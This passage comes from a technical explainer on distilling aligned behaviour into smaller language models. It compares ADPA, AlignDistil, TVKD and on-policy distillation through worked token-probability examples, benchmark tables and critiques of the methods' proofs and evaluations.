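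Gao and colleagues also keep scores only for each teacher's 50 most likely tokens, mainly to save computation. If a token is in the aligned teacher's top 50 but not the reference teacher's, they substitute the reference teacher's lowest stored probability. If that is 0.0006, the odd token's log-ratio falls from 2.30 to 0.51, and "mixed" again scores higher. They drop any token outside the aligned teacher's top 50, so a nonsense word can't get the top score just because its tiny probability rose tenfold. This leaves fewer candidates, but the preference term would still put all the probability on the highest-scoring one.

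The cutoff also discards useful evidence. A token that DPO pushed out of the top 50 is probably one that people disliked. Dropping it from the sum effectively gives it a score of zero, which is better than the score of a token that DPO made slightly less likely.

Two other uses of the same scores did worse on the 1.8-billion-parameter student. A student trained to predict only the highest-scoring token at each position won 41.8% of comparisons with ADPA. One trained to match the probabilities produced by applying the softmax function to the scores won 28.2%. The second result isn't surprising, because scores multiplied by a small β are nearly equal. In the three-token example, the target would be 31%, 36% and 33%, which gives the student almost no guidance.

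### What the students gained

Gao and colleagues tested four students. The 500-million and 1.8-billion students learned from Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.2-1B from an 8-billion LLaMA model, and LLaMA-2-7B from a 13-billion one. These are the MT-Bench scores with DPO-MIX-7K:

| Student | Start | SFT | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M | 2.54 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
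| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 |
| Danube2-1.8B | 3.80 | 3.97 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.26 | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 |

ADPA+ has the highest score for every student, but it closed less of the gap between the supervised baseline (SFT) and the teacher when the student was smaller. It closed 8% of the gap for the 500-million-parameter student, about a quarter for LLaMA-3.2-1B, and 40% for LLaMA-2-7B, whose teacher was less than twice its size.

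ADPA alone is less consistent. On LLaMA-2-7B, it scored 4.53 on one test, below the supervised baseline's 4.70, but on AlpacaEval the baseline won only 21.6% of comparisons with ADPA. Versions of GPT-4 judged both tests. Answer length may explain the difference, because judges are biased towards long answers. Gao and colleagues report the plain win rate, while Zhang and colleagues also report one that corrects for this bias.

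DCKD isn't clearly better than older forms of distillation. LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 3.74 when it trained on answers the teacher had written (Kim and Rush's sequence-level method), well above DCKD's 3.50 and fairly close to ADPA. With HelpSteer2, a preference dataset focused on helpfulness, DCKD scored 3.44, below ordinary distillation's 3.58. ADPA scored 3.62 there and ADPA+ scored 3.99, so combining DCKD and ADPA seems to work better than using either alone.

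The gains also seem to reflect how the student answers more than what it can do. ADPA raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's average on six standard benchmarks from 42.0 to 43.4, mostly because of a 7-point gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the student's score fell from 6.8% to 5.3%, while the teacher solved 48%.

### Which parts of ADPA matter

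The best evidence for following the change from the reference teacher to the aligned one comes from removing the reference teacher. The student then maximizes the expected log-probability under the aligned teacher alone. This objective is still linear in the student's probabilities and favors the aligned teacher's most likely token, so the main difference between the two versions is the subtraction. Without it, the win rate against full ADPA fell from 50.0% to 31.6% for the 500-million-parameter student and to 36.6% for the 1.8-billion-parameter one, but only to 46.2% for LLaMA-2-7B. The reference teacher evidently helps the smaller students a lot, but it may not matter much for a student closer to its teacher in size.

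The source of the text matters too. Gao and colleagues had the teachers score different answers, then compared the resulting 1.8-billion students with the standard version:

| Text that the teachers scored | Win rate against standard ADPA |
|---|---|
| The student's own answers (standard) | 50.0% |
| Dispreferred answers from the data | 49.1% |
| Preferred answers from the data | 30.6% |
| Answers written by the teacher | 30.5% |

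They attribute this to training the student on its own text, which is what it has to continue once deployed. That explanation fits three of the rows, but the dispreferred answers worked about as well, and the student didn't write those either. Perhaps text works well when it contains the kind of mistakes a weak model makes, because training on the scores can then correct them.

Gao and colleagues tried values of the preference weight γ from 0.5 to 5 on the 1.8-billion-parameter student and scored its answers with FsfairX, a separate reward model. Scores rose as γ increased to 3, then fell at 5, the only higher value they tried, so the turning point is approximate. They call this decline over-optimization, meaning that the student follows the advantage signal too closely and generalizes less well.

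Only models scored the answers in these experiments. GPT-4 graded the final answers, and FsfairX was used both to choose the checkpoints and to measure the effect of γ. The results show that other models score the students' answers higher, which is weaker than showing that people prefer them.

### A second group's results

Kwon and colleagues reran DCKD and ADPA with the same pair of LLaMA models and the same two datasets, but used GPT-4o mini as the judge and asked only single-turn MT-Bench questions.

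| Method | DPO-MIX-7K | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.56 | 3.43 |
| DPO | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| DCKD | 3.55 | 3.51 |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 3.57 |

ADPA led DPO by 0.48 points in the original experiments on DPO-MIX-7K. In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, that lead shrank to 0.03, and ADPA fell behind on HelpSteer2. ADPA still beat DPO in direct comparisons, where DPO won 47.0% and 44.5% of the time. Kwon and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they didn't test ADPA+, the strongest version. Even so, plain DPO on a 1-billion-parameter model competes much better with ADPA than the original results suggest.

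The paper's own method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), scored 3.97 and 3.98. It trains the student with a DPO-style loss and adds the change in the teacher's value *V(c)* at every token. As in the DPO derivation, all the values cancel except those at the ends of the two answers. The teacher therefore contributes one number per pair, which strengthens or weakens the gradient on every token in both answers.

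Kwon and colleagues argue that this addition can't change the best policy, because it has the form of potential-based reward shaping. That guarantee requires the value of a finished answer to be zero, but then the addition would vanish from the loss. The addition has an effect only if the computed final values are nonzero, in which case the guarantee doesn't strictly hold. The method may well work, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

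### Building a target out of the change

AlignDistil, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the same change in probabilities but gives the student a definite place to stop. Its derivation starts from the usual RLHF objective, with the DPO score as the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model still in place. Let β<sub>0</sub> be the constant used in DPO, β the strength of the penalty now, and κ = β<sub>0</sub>/β. Collecting terms at each prefix gives a target distribution:

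$$q^*(a \mid c) \propto q_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)\left(\frac{q_{\text{al}}(a \mid c)}{q_{\text{ref}}(a \mid c)}\right)^{\kappa}$$

In terms of logits, the target is a weighted combination of the two models:

$$z^* = \kappa\, z_{\text{al}} + (1-\kappa)\, z_{\text{ref}}$$

The student minimizes the reverse KL to this target. At κ = 1, the target is the aligned model, so the student just learns to copy it. At κ = 2, the target applies the change twice, so the probabilities of "clear", "mixed" and "thin" become 0.09, 0.83 and 0.08. The training signal disappears once the student matches these probabilities, whereas the signal from ADPA's preference term never disappears.

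This is exactly equivalent to RLHF with the DPO reward when κ = 1, but only approximately equivalent for other values. Zhang and colleagues present the equivalence as exact. Their proof drops the factor that makes the target's probabilities add up to 1, treating it as a constant, but the factor depends on the prefix, which includes what the student has already written. When κ = 1, the factor equals 1 everywhere, so dropping it has no effect. For other values, dropping it ignores how an early token affects the choices available later.

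The version they tested differs from the theorem in two ways. They replaced the reference model with a *reverse DPO model*, which they trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that it prefers the worse answers. They also let the strength of the change vary by position:

$$z^*_t = z_{\text{al}} + \alpha_t\,(z_{\text{al}} - z_{\text{rev}}), \qquad \alpha_t = r \cdot \text{TV}_t + 0.001$$

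TV<sub>t</sub> is the total variation distance between the two models' distributions, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. In the main experiments, *r* was between 10 and 20. The student nearly copies the DPO model where the two models agree, and its target exaggerates the difference where they disagree.

In the AlignDistil experiments, the student, the DPO model and the reverse DPO model all started from the same Qwen model and had about 1.5 billion parameters, so no teacher was larger than the student. The results are therefore evidence about training on token-level preference signals, but they don't show whether the target would suit a student much smaller than the models that define it.

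On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 12.6% to 14.4% with DPO, and to 19.5% with AlignDistil on the student's own text. The student thus outperformed the DPO model that helped define its target, which is the purpose of the exaggeration. With the original reference model in place of the reverse one, the student reached 16.5%. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family as the student.

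In a version trained on recorded answers, fixing the strength at 2.0 for every position gave a win rate of 25.2%, compared with 21.2% when the strength varied. It also made answers 83% longer and moved the student further from the DPO model. Zhang and colleagues regard this as over-optimization, though the fixed strength scored higher even when the judge's results were corrected for length.

AlignDistil scored 21.2% when trained on recorded answers, using only the preferred ones, and slightly less, 19.5%, when trained on the student's own text. ADPA did badly with preferred answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a DPO model's scores are more reliable on the answers it was trained on, but the same should be true of ADPA's teacher. The difference may come from ADPA's supervised term, which AlignDistil lacks. That term already trains the student to predict the preferred answers, so also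 training on the teacher's scores for those answers may add little.

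## How does on-policy distillation grade text that the student wrote itself?

ADPA scores answers that the student wrote before that stage of training, whereas in on-policy distillation the student keeps writing new answers as it learns. On-policy distillation also needs only one teacher, because each token's score compares the teacher with the student rather than with an earlier version of the teacher.

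### One training step

Thinking Machines published code for the simplest version, which repeats these steps:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software records the log-probability the student gave each token.
2. The teacher reads each prompt and answer in a single pass and returns its own log-probabilities for the same tokens.
3. Each token's reward is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
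4. The trainer adjusts the student to make tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, in proportion to the size of the reward.

The direction of the update is

$$g = \sum_t r_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid c_t), \qquad r_t = \log\frac{q(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

where θ stands for the student's parameters. This is a *policy gradient*, the kind of update that reinforcement learning uses, except that every token has its own reward. Reinforcement learning software often already penalizes distance from a reference model. Thinking Machines therefore needed to change only about one line, which puts the teacher in the reference model's place.

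The reward depends on the student's own probability, but the trainer treats it as a fixed number when computing the gradient. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this gives the gradient of the reverse KL. If the trainer differentiated the sampled loss log π − log *q* directly, the student would learn nothing from the teacher. The teacher's term doesn't depend on the student's parameters θ, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of the remaining term averages to zero over the student's choices.

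On-policy distillation saves compute because the small model generates the text, which is the slow step, and the large model only scores it. Each token's reward depends only on the text up to that token, so the trainer can also use unfinished answers.

### Why the student's own mistakes are useful

Errors can compound quickly. Suppose a student gets one token in a thousand wrong on familiar prefixes but, in the worst case, gets every token wrong after its first mistake. A 200-token answer would then contain about 19 errors on average, compared with 0.2 if the student recovered immediately from each mistake.

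A teacher's own answers seldom show how to recover from mistakes that only the student makes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores what the student writes after such a mistake, so the student gets feedback where it needs it. Song and Zheng add two conditions from imitation learning theory: the teacher must be able to recover from the student's mistakes, and the student must be able to learn what the teacher would do after those mistakes.

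Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy Distillation for Any Model Family* (2025) tested how much of the training text should come from the student. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The teacher was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student a 1.5-billion one. Hugging Face tried five mixtures of teacher-written and student-written text, and the student did best when it wrote all of it. These runs used forward KL, so the benefit came from the source of the text, not from a switch to reverse KL. In the final results, the student's score rose from 0.08 to 0.65, compared with 0.71 for the teacher.

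This advantage may not carry over to learning from preferences. AlignDistil did slightly better when trained on recorded answers than on the student's own, and ADPA did about as well with dispreferred answers from the dataset as with the student's own.

A student's own text also limits what it can learn. If the student almost never writes a useful token, the teacher can almost never reward that token. Thinking Machines therefore first fine-tuned its student on text from another model, which makes new tokens possible, and then used on-policy distillation to choose among them.

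### Imitation and preference can disagree

Given the same prefix as before, "The evidence for this claim is", the student might give "clear", "mixed" and "thin" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The teacher is the aligned one from the earlier example.

| Token | Student | Aligned teacher | Reward | Part due to preference tuning | Part due to the untuned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clear" | 0.70 | 0.25 | −1.03 | −0.69 | −0.34 |
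| "mixed" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 | +0.69 | +0.41 |
| "thin" | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.41 | −0.29 | +0.69 |

The average reward, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.46, so the reverse KL at this prefix is 0.46.

"Thin" gets a positive reward even though preference tuning made it less likely. The last two columns show why. The reward for any token splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{q_{\text{al}}}{\pi} = \log\frac{q_{\text{al}}}{q_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

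The first part is the preference score from the earlier sections, before multiplying by β. The second is the gap between the student and the teacher from before preference tuning, including differences in knowledge, style and habit. The student writes "thin" less often than either version of the teacher, so the second part outweighs the first.

The reward for "thin" is zero once the student gives the token a probability of 0.15, so training doesn't create a lasting preference for it. But during training, a token's reward isn't a reliable guide to what people prefer, and a student that is far from its teacher will get much of its signal from the second part.

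Direct-OPD, which Song and Zheng describe, keeps only the first part and applies it to the student's own starting probabilities. It trains the student to make the same relative change that reinforcement learning made to a teacher. In the example, the target would be about 0.42 for "clear", 0.48 for "mixed" and 0.09 for "thin", so "thin" now becomes slightly less likely. This is close to the aim of ADPA, but with a definite target.

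A similar conflict arises when there is a right answer. Lin and colleagues point out that the sign of a token's reward depends only on which model is more confident in it. A token in a correct solution can therefore get a negative reward because the student was more confident than the teacher, and a token in a wrong solution can get a positive one. They set such rewards to zero and report better results than ordinary on-policy distillation on six reasoning benchmarks. A developer could try the same with preferences, but a person or a model would have to judge the whole answer, which is much less reliable than checking it against an answer key.

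### One token, a few or the whole vocabulary

Developers can choose between three versions of the method, which differ in how many of the teacher's probabilities they use at each position:

- *Sampled-token* distillation scores only the written token. Lin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted version.
- *Top-k* distillation compares the two models on the *k* most likely tokens at each position, according to either the student or the teacher.
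- *Full-vocabulary* distillation computes the reverse KL exactly at each position.

For a 10,000-token answer and a 150,000-token vocabulary, the teacher would have to supply 10,000 numbers for the first version, 160,000 for the second with *k* = 16, and 1.5 billion for the third.

In the three-token example, the full-vocabulary version always pushes the student's logits by −0.40 for "clear", +0.31 for "mixed" and +0.09 for "thin". The sampled-token version gives the same pushes on average, but any one sample can be misleading. If the student writes "thin", the positive reward raises "thin" and lowers the other two, including "mixed", the teacher's most probable token. If the student writes "clear", the penalty raises "mixed" twice as much as "thin", only because the student gives "mixed" twice the probability of "thin". The teacher gives it four times the probability, but the update from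 this sample doesn't reflect that ratio.

A top-2 version would compare only the student's two most likely tokens, "clear" and "mixed", after rescaling each model's probabilities for them to add up to 1. The student would get no direct feedback on "thin". Song and Zheng describe hybrids that score the top few tokens exactly and use sampling to correct for the rest, so that the gradient matches the full-vocabulary gradient on average.

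*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* measured how much the extra tokens help. The student was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning. The researchers compared *k* = 1, 4, 16 and 64 with the sampled-token version, keeping other settings fixed, and averaged the results on three mathematics benchmarks. Only *k* = 1 was clearly worse. Raising *k* above 4 barely improved the scores, though training was smoother with 16 or 64. Sampled-token distillation did about as well as the larger sets.

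It may seem odd that one sampled token works while the single most likely one doesn't. The researchers' explanation is that sampling covers all the likely tokens over the course of training. Top-1 always looks at the student's favorite, and a small change in the student can replace that favorite with another token, so the signal jumps around. (Their formula also rescales the chosen tokens' probabilities to add up to 1, which would leave a top-1 student with no signal at all. The top-1 runs presumably did something slightly different.)

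The teacher and student in this test were unusually similar. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found a bigger difference with a teacher that had acquired a new style of reasoning through fine-tuning. Both models had 7 billion parameters. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
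| Sampled-token | 36.4 |
| Sampled-token, ignoring problematic special tokens | 40.7 |
| Top-k, using the teacher's favorites | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Most of the gap between the sampled-token and top-k versions disappears once the trainer ignores certain special tokens. The student might write a marker, such as the one that opens a reasoning passage, as three tokens where the teacher would use different ones. The teacher then gives the student's first token a low probability, which penalizes the student for correct text.

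Even this improvement is uncertain, because about three-quarters of the rise in the average comes from solving five more problems on one of the five benchmarks, AIME'24. That benchmark has only 30 competition problems, and the score on it rose from 10.0 to 26.7. The two experiments suggest that the sampled-token version is adequate when the models resemble each other and use the same tokens, but neither tested open-ended answers, where many different words may be acceptable.

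Fu and colleagues also found that most sampled tokens get a negative reward. The average reward at a prefix is minus the reverse KL, so it can never be positive. One remedy is to subtract that average from each reward, as a method called vOPD does. In the example, this changes the rewards to −0.57, +1.56 and +0.87. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the chosen token leaves the expected update unchanged, but it can make the updates less noisy.

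### What the immediate reward leaves out

The basic method scores each token only by its own reward, so an early token that looks reasonable in context isn't penalized for errors it leads to later. In an example from Thinking Machines, a wrong final answer isn't penalized either, because it is predictable from the text before it.

To see what is missing, start with the reverse KL between the two models' probabilities for whole answers. Write *s<sub>t</sub>* for ∇ log π(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *c<sub>t</sub>*). The direction that reduces this divergence fastest is

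$$-\nabla_\theta D(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big)\Big(\sum_t s_t\Big)\right]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives a term *r<sub>k</sub>s<sub>t</sub>* for every pair of positions. If *k* comes before *t*, the reward is already settled when the student chooses *y<sub>t</sub>*, and *s<sub>t</sub>* averages to zero over that choice, so the term vanishes. If *k* comes after *t*, the reward depends on a prefix that contains *y<sub>t</sub>*, so the term generally stays:

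$$-\nabla_\theta D(\pi \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Big(r_t + \sum_{k>t} r_k\Big)s_t\right]$$

On-policy distillation usually keeps *r<sub>t</sub>* and drops the second sum. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the result a biased but low-variance substitute. This gradient is correct for matching the teacher at each prefix, but not over whole answers. *GR-OPD* (2026) gives the same decomposition and credits MiniLLM, an early on-policy method, with a detailed derivation.

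Once the student has chosen a token, the dropped sum is, on average, minus the reverse KL over the rest of the answer. Suppose this remaining KL is 0.1 after "clear", 0.2 after "thin" and 1.0 after "mixed", where it is highest because the student hasn't yet learned to discuss mixed evidence. The full credit is then −1.13 for "clear", +0.21 for "thin" and +0.10 for "mixed", so "thin" now gets more credit than "mixed".

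*Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) proves that adding the future terms is equivalent to keeping the token-level method and changing the teacher. The changed teacher gives more probability to tokens after which the two models agree more closely. In this example, it would give "clear" a probability of 0.40 (compared with 0.25 from the real teacher), "mixed" 0.39 (compared with 0.60) and "thin" 0.22 (compared with 0.15).

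Whether the full gradient is an improvement depends on the aim. If a small student can never discuss mixed evidence well, it might be better for it to avoid the subject. But people preferred answers that admit doubt, and the full gradient would teach the student to admit doubt less often than its teacher does. The two methods would have the same goal if the student could match the teacher perfectly everywhere, so the choice between them matters most when the student is too small to do so.

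The future terms also make training much noisier. The token-level version gives each of the *T* tokens in an answer one reward, while the full version gives each up to *T*. Fu and colleagues show that an upper bound on the variance grows with *T*<sup>2</sup> in the token-level version and *T*<sup>4</sup> in the full version. Going from 100 tokens to 1,000 therefore multiplies the first bound by 100 and the second by 10,000. These are worst cases, but Fu and colleagues also found in a small simulated task that giving more weight to future rewards raised the variance and made training less stable.

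A compromise is to multiply a reward that comes *n* tokens later by γ<sup>*n*</sup>, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 (not the weight in ADPA). Setting γ to 0 keeps only the immediate reward, and setting it to 1 gives the full sum. Thinking Machines found no benefit from values above 0. Song and Zheng report that in γOPD, another study, the full sum narrowed the student's choices to a few tokens and an intermediate value worked better.

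Future rewards don't solve every problem with long answers either. Fu and colleagues show a student stuck in a repetition loop while its teacher continues to give the repeated text high probability, since repetition is easy to predict. Adding future rewards could even reinforce the loop. Song and Zheng report a similar problem with MiniLLM, which includes future rewards. Without safeguards such as mixing in the teacher's choices and correcting for length, its student quickly learned to write repetitive, short or meaningless answers.

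### How much computing it saves

The best-known evidence for efficiency comes from the Qwen team's 2025 report on Qwen3, in figures that Thinking Machines reproduces. Both methods started from the same kind of off-policy distillation:

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
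| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on both tests with a tenth of the computing time. Its 1,800 hours presumably don't include training the teacher. A developer who already has a good teacher, or who wants to train several students with one, will save much more computing time than a developer who has to train a teacher for just one student.

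Thinking Machines tried to reproduce the result. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 60% on AIME'24 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines estimates that further fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, and that distillation therefore used 9 to 30 times less compute. The 30-fold estimate includes the compute needed to write the answers for fine-tuning.

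The figure of 2 million prompts is an extrapolation. The teacher was no larger than the student. Thinking Machines calculated the compute as if it had used Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but according to a footnote it used Qwen3-8B, which performed slightly better. The experiment is good evidence that token-level feedback is efficient, but it provides little evidence about learning from a larger model.

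Hugging Face's comparison on Countdown did use larger teachers. When teacher and student shared a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), distillation scored about twice as high as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. With different tokenizers and a method for aligning them, it scored about 20% higher. The students could hardly play the game at the start, so reinforcement learning would rarely have found a correct solution to reward, whereas a teacher can also give useful feedback on failed attempts.

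All these tests have answers that a program can check, so the results don't show whether a small model would learn human preferences with as little compute. Thinking Machines came closest to testing this when it trained a model on company documents and then restored its ability to follow instructions, which is a behavior rather than a math skill.

There may be another reason not to train small models directly with reinforcement learning. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter model, built by a team at Alibaba, that converts images of documents into text. When the team first ran the same reinforcement learning on models with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, the smaller one moved further from its starting point and the quality of its tables became less stable. They therefore used the 4-billion model as a teacher for the 0.8-billion one, comparing the two on the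 student's top-k tokens.

The finished model scored 96.58 on OmniDocBench, a test of document conversion, ahead of much larger models. The score isn't due to distillation alone, because the team also averaged the parameters of several trained variants to produce the final model. The reported comparison is between reinforcement learning at two model sizes. It supports doing reinforcement learning on the larger model, but doesn't measure how much distillation improved the small one.

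### Who uses it in 2026

On-policy distillation has become common among developers that publish their training methods. Fu and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 as using it or close variants. DeepSeek says it trained separate experts for different domains, then used on-policy distillation to combine them in its V4 models. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists NVIDIA as another adopter. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also used an earlier version of the student as a teacher in areas that no specialist covered, to keep the student from forgetting what it knew.

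Many of these developers use distillation mainly to teach one student the skills of several specialists, rather than to make a model smaller. They train the specialists separately because training one model on everything at once can improve one skill at the expense of another. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, mostly for programming and other work with tools. Each answer the student writes goes to the specialist for that kind of task.

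Reports differ on how much of the teacher's distribution to use. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists and scored only the sampled token, although its software could compare full distributions. It also turned off rewards for correct answers during this stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes full-vocabulary scoring with twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. The teachers don't all fit on the processors at once, so the system loads them one at a time. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes, reports that DeepSeek also uses the full vocabulary because sampled-token estimates are too noisy.

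The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the case closest to preference training. The model's developers trained one expert for reasoning and tool use, and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. They then trained a single student on both experts using full-vocabulary reverse KL. The type of task determines which expert scores each answer, so the student may get few or no scores from the second expert on programming tasks, for example. When the second expert does score an answer, the student learns to match that expert's entire distribution, which mixes its preferences with all its other writing habits.

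## What do token labels tell a student that whole-answer labels do not?

Thinking Machines shows how a teacher model graded one wrong answer token by token. The question, from the SimpleBench benchmark, is about ice cubes in a frying pan, and the right answer is zero because the ice melts. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, treats it as a pure math problem and gets it wrong. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solves it. The teacher heavily penalizes the tokens that begin the phrases that lead the student to its mistake. It gives almost no penalty to the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the text before it.

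A whole-answer label would be a single number. In the basic reinforcement learning method that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, every token in the answer gets the same push, equal to the answer's reward minus a baseline. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the baseline is the student's average on this question, 0.25. Each token then gets −0.25. The probabilities in this table are invented, but the pattern follows the frying-pan example:

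| Part of the answer | Whole-answer label | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the mistaken approach | −0.25 | 0.90 | 0.05 | −2.89 |
| A correct step of addition | −0.25 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| The wrong final answer | −0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |

The two kinds of label are on different scales, so only their patterns can be compared. The whole-answer label penalizes the correct addition as much as the original mistake.

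### Is the blame in the right place?

The token scores seem about right for this answer. Once the student starts adding up ice cubes, the sum follows from that approach. A heavy penalty on the sum could teach the student to write "zero" after an argument for some other number. If the student instead learns to start differently, it also avoids the wrong conclusion.

A reader would still object mainly to the final answer, but the token scores barely penalize it. This matters if the student is too small to spot the trick at the start, because the most useful thing it could learn might then be to correct itself near the end by noting that ice melts. The teacher's scores encourage that correction only if the teacher would often make it at that point, and here the teacher mostly continues the mistake. If the teacher shared the student's misconception, no token would get much of a penalty, but checking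 against an answer key would still show that the answer was wrong.

### More information, but about the teacher

Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning gives the student a roughly fixed number of bits per answer, while distillation gives an amount that grows with the number of tokens. A right-or-wrong label carries at most one bit, however long the answer is, and less if the result is predictable. If the student is right 10% of the time, the label carries about 0.47 bits.

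Thinking Machines measured the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math with reinforcement learning, then using the result as a teacher for the original model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final score on AIME'24, and on-policy distillation reached the same score in fewer than 10. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. In another run, the student trained on 5,120 of its own answers to a single math problem and roughly matched the teacher on AIME'24.

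The 70 steps still had to happen first. Thinking Machines explains that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and that distillation can skip this search once someone has found one. The experiment therefore shows how fast a student can copy a known strategy, but it doesn't test how much token labels would speed up the search for a new one.

A similar limit applies to preferences. If a teacher learned from 7,000 preference pairs, the recorded choices supplied at most 7,000 bits. Having that teacher score a million tokens adds no information about what people chose. The scores do give the student the teacher's way of generalizing from those choices, which draws on everything else the large model has learned. That may well be better than what a small student would work out from the same pairs, but it is still the teacher's guess about what people would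 prefer.

### Noise and bias

With enough whole-answer labels, the pushes on harmless phrases average out, as they do in DPO, but this can take many answers. Suppose choosing one token over another raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 52%. The student would need to write about 5,000 answers with each token before the difference reached two standard errors. A teacher with accurate scores could supply the same information in one pass.

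*S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that with one reward at the end, most tokens in an answer get credit of the same sign, and a few patterns that strongly influence the reward model can then dominate training. This depends on the trainer having only a poor estimate of the reward an unfinished answer will get. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, trains a second network to make that estimate, so a token can get credit for raising the predicted reward. Training on whole-answer rewards can therefore give different tokens different credit, but the credit is only as accurate as the second network's predictions.

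DPO has no such network. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) found that models are much less certain about the first tokens of an answer than about later ones. DPO's implicit reward gives every token equal weight, so the many later tokens dilute the effect of the few early ones. This is a drawback if the first tokens commit the student to an approach, as they can in a math problem.

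Training on token scores is less noisy than training on whole-answer labels, but it biases the student toward the teacher's preferences, and more data won't correct the teacher's mistakes. With enough answers, whole-answer training approaches whatever the judge of those answers rewards. That judge can be wrong too, but an answer key or a person can replace it more easily for whole answers than for single tokens.

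### ADPA's comparison of the three grains

Gao and colleagues compared whole-answer, token-level and distribution-level signals from the same two teachers, one from before DPO and one from after it. The first two students trained with PPO. The whole-answer student received the sum of its token scores as a single reward at the end, while the token-level student received a separate score for each token it wrote. The distribution-level student trained with ADPA, which uses the scores of all the likely tokens at each position.

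| Signal | Training | AlpacaEval win rate against ADPA |
|---|---|---|
| One reward per answer | PPO | 27.7% |
| One reward per written token | PPO | 40.0% |
| Scores for all likely tokens | ADPA | 50.0% (the reference point) |

The first two rows are the best evidence here. For any given answer, the two students' rewards add up to the same total, so the two methods have the same goal. The gap of about 12 points suggests that training went better with rewards throughout the answer, although the students were each compared only with ADPA, not with each other. The gap doesn't prove that the credit went to the right tokens, because splitting a reward evenly over all tokens also helped in Chan and colleagues' dialogue experiments, and Gao and colleagues didn't include an even split.

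The step from 40% to 50% is harder to interpret because the training algorithm also changed. The PPO students wrote new answers during training, and PPO credits an early token with later rewards. ADPA uses stored answers and counts only each token's immediate score. Gao and colleagues attribute ADPA's more stable training to both the richer signal and the offline method. The richer signal doesn't seem to be enough by itself, because the two students trained on ordinary distillation targets made from the same scores did about as badly against ADPA as the PPO students did.

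They also give a theoretical argument based on how many samples it takes to find the best next token at a given prefix. Let |𝒜| be the vocabulary size and *n* the number of tokens still to come.

- With distribution-level advantages, the trainer looks up the token with the highest score, which takes a constant number of samples, or *O*(1).
- With token-level rewards, it has to try every token, which takes *O*(|𝒜|).
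- With whole-answer rewards, it has to try every possible continuation, which takes *O*(|𝒜|<sup>*n*</sup>). For a vocabulary of 32,000 and 100 remaining tokens, that is about 10<sup>450</sup>.

The first case is easy because it assumes that the teacher's advantages are already correct. But the teacher learned from whole-answer labels, so it had to work out each token's credit itself, and it probably didn't do so perfectly. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often the summed token scores favored the preferred answer in held-out pairs. A variant of DPO designed to improve credit assignment got 73.6% right, and ordinary DPO did worse. Some of the recorded preferences may be mistakes, but where they are correct, a wrong total means that some of the token scores are wrong.

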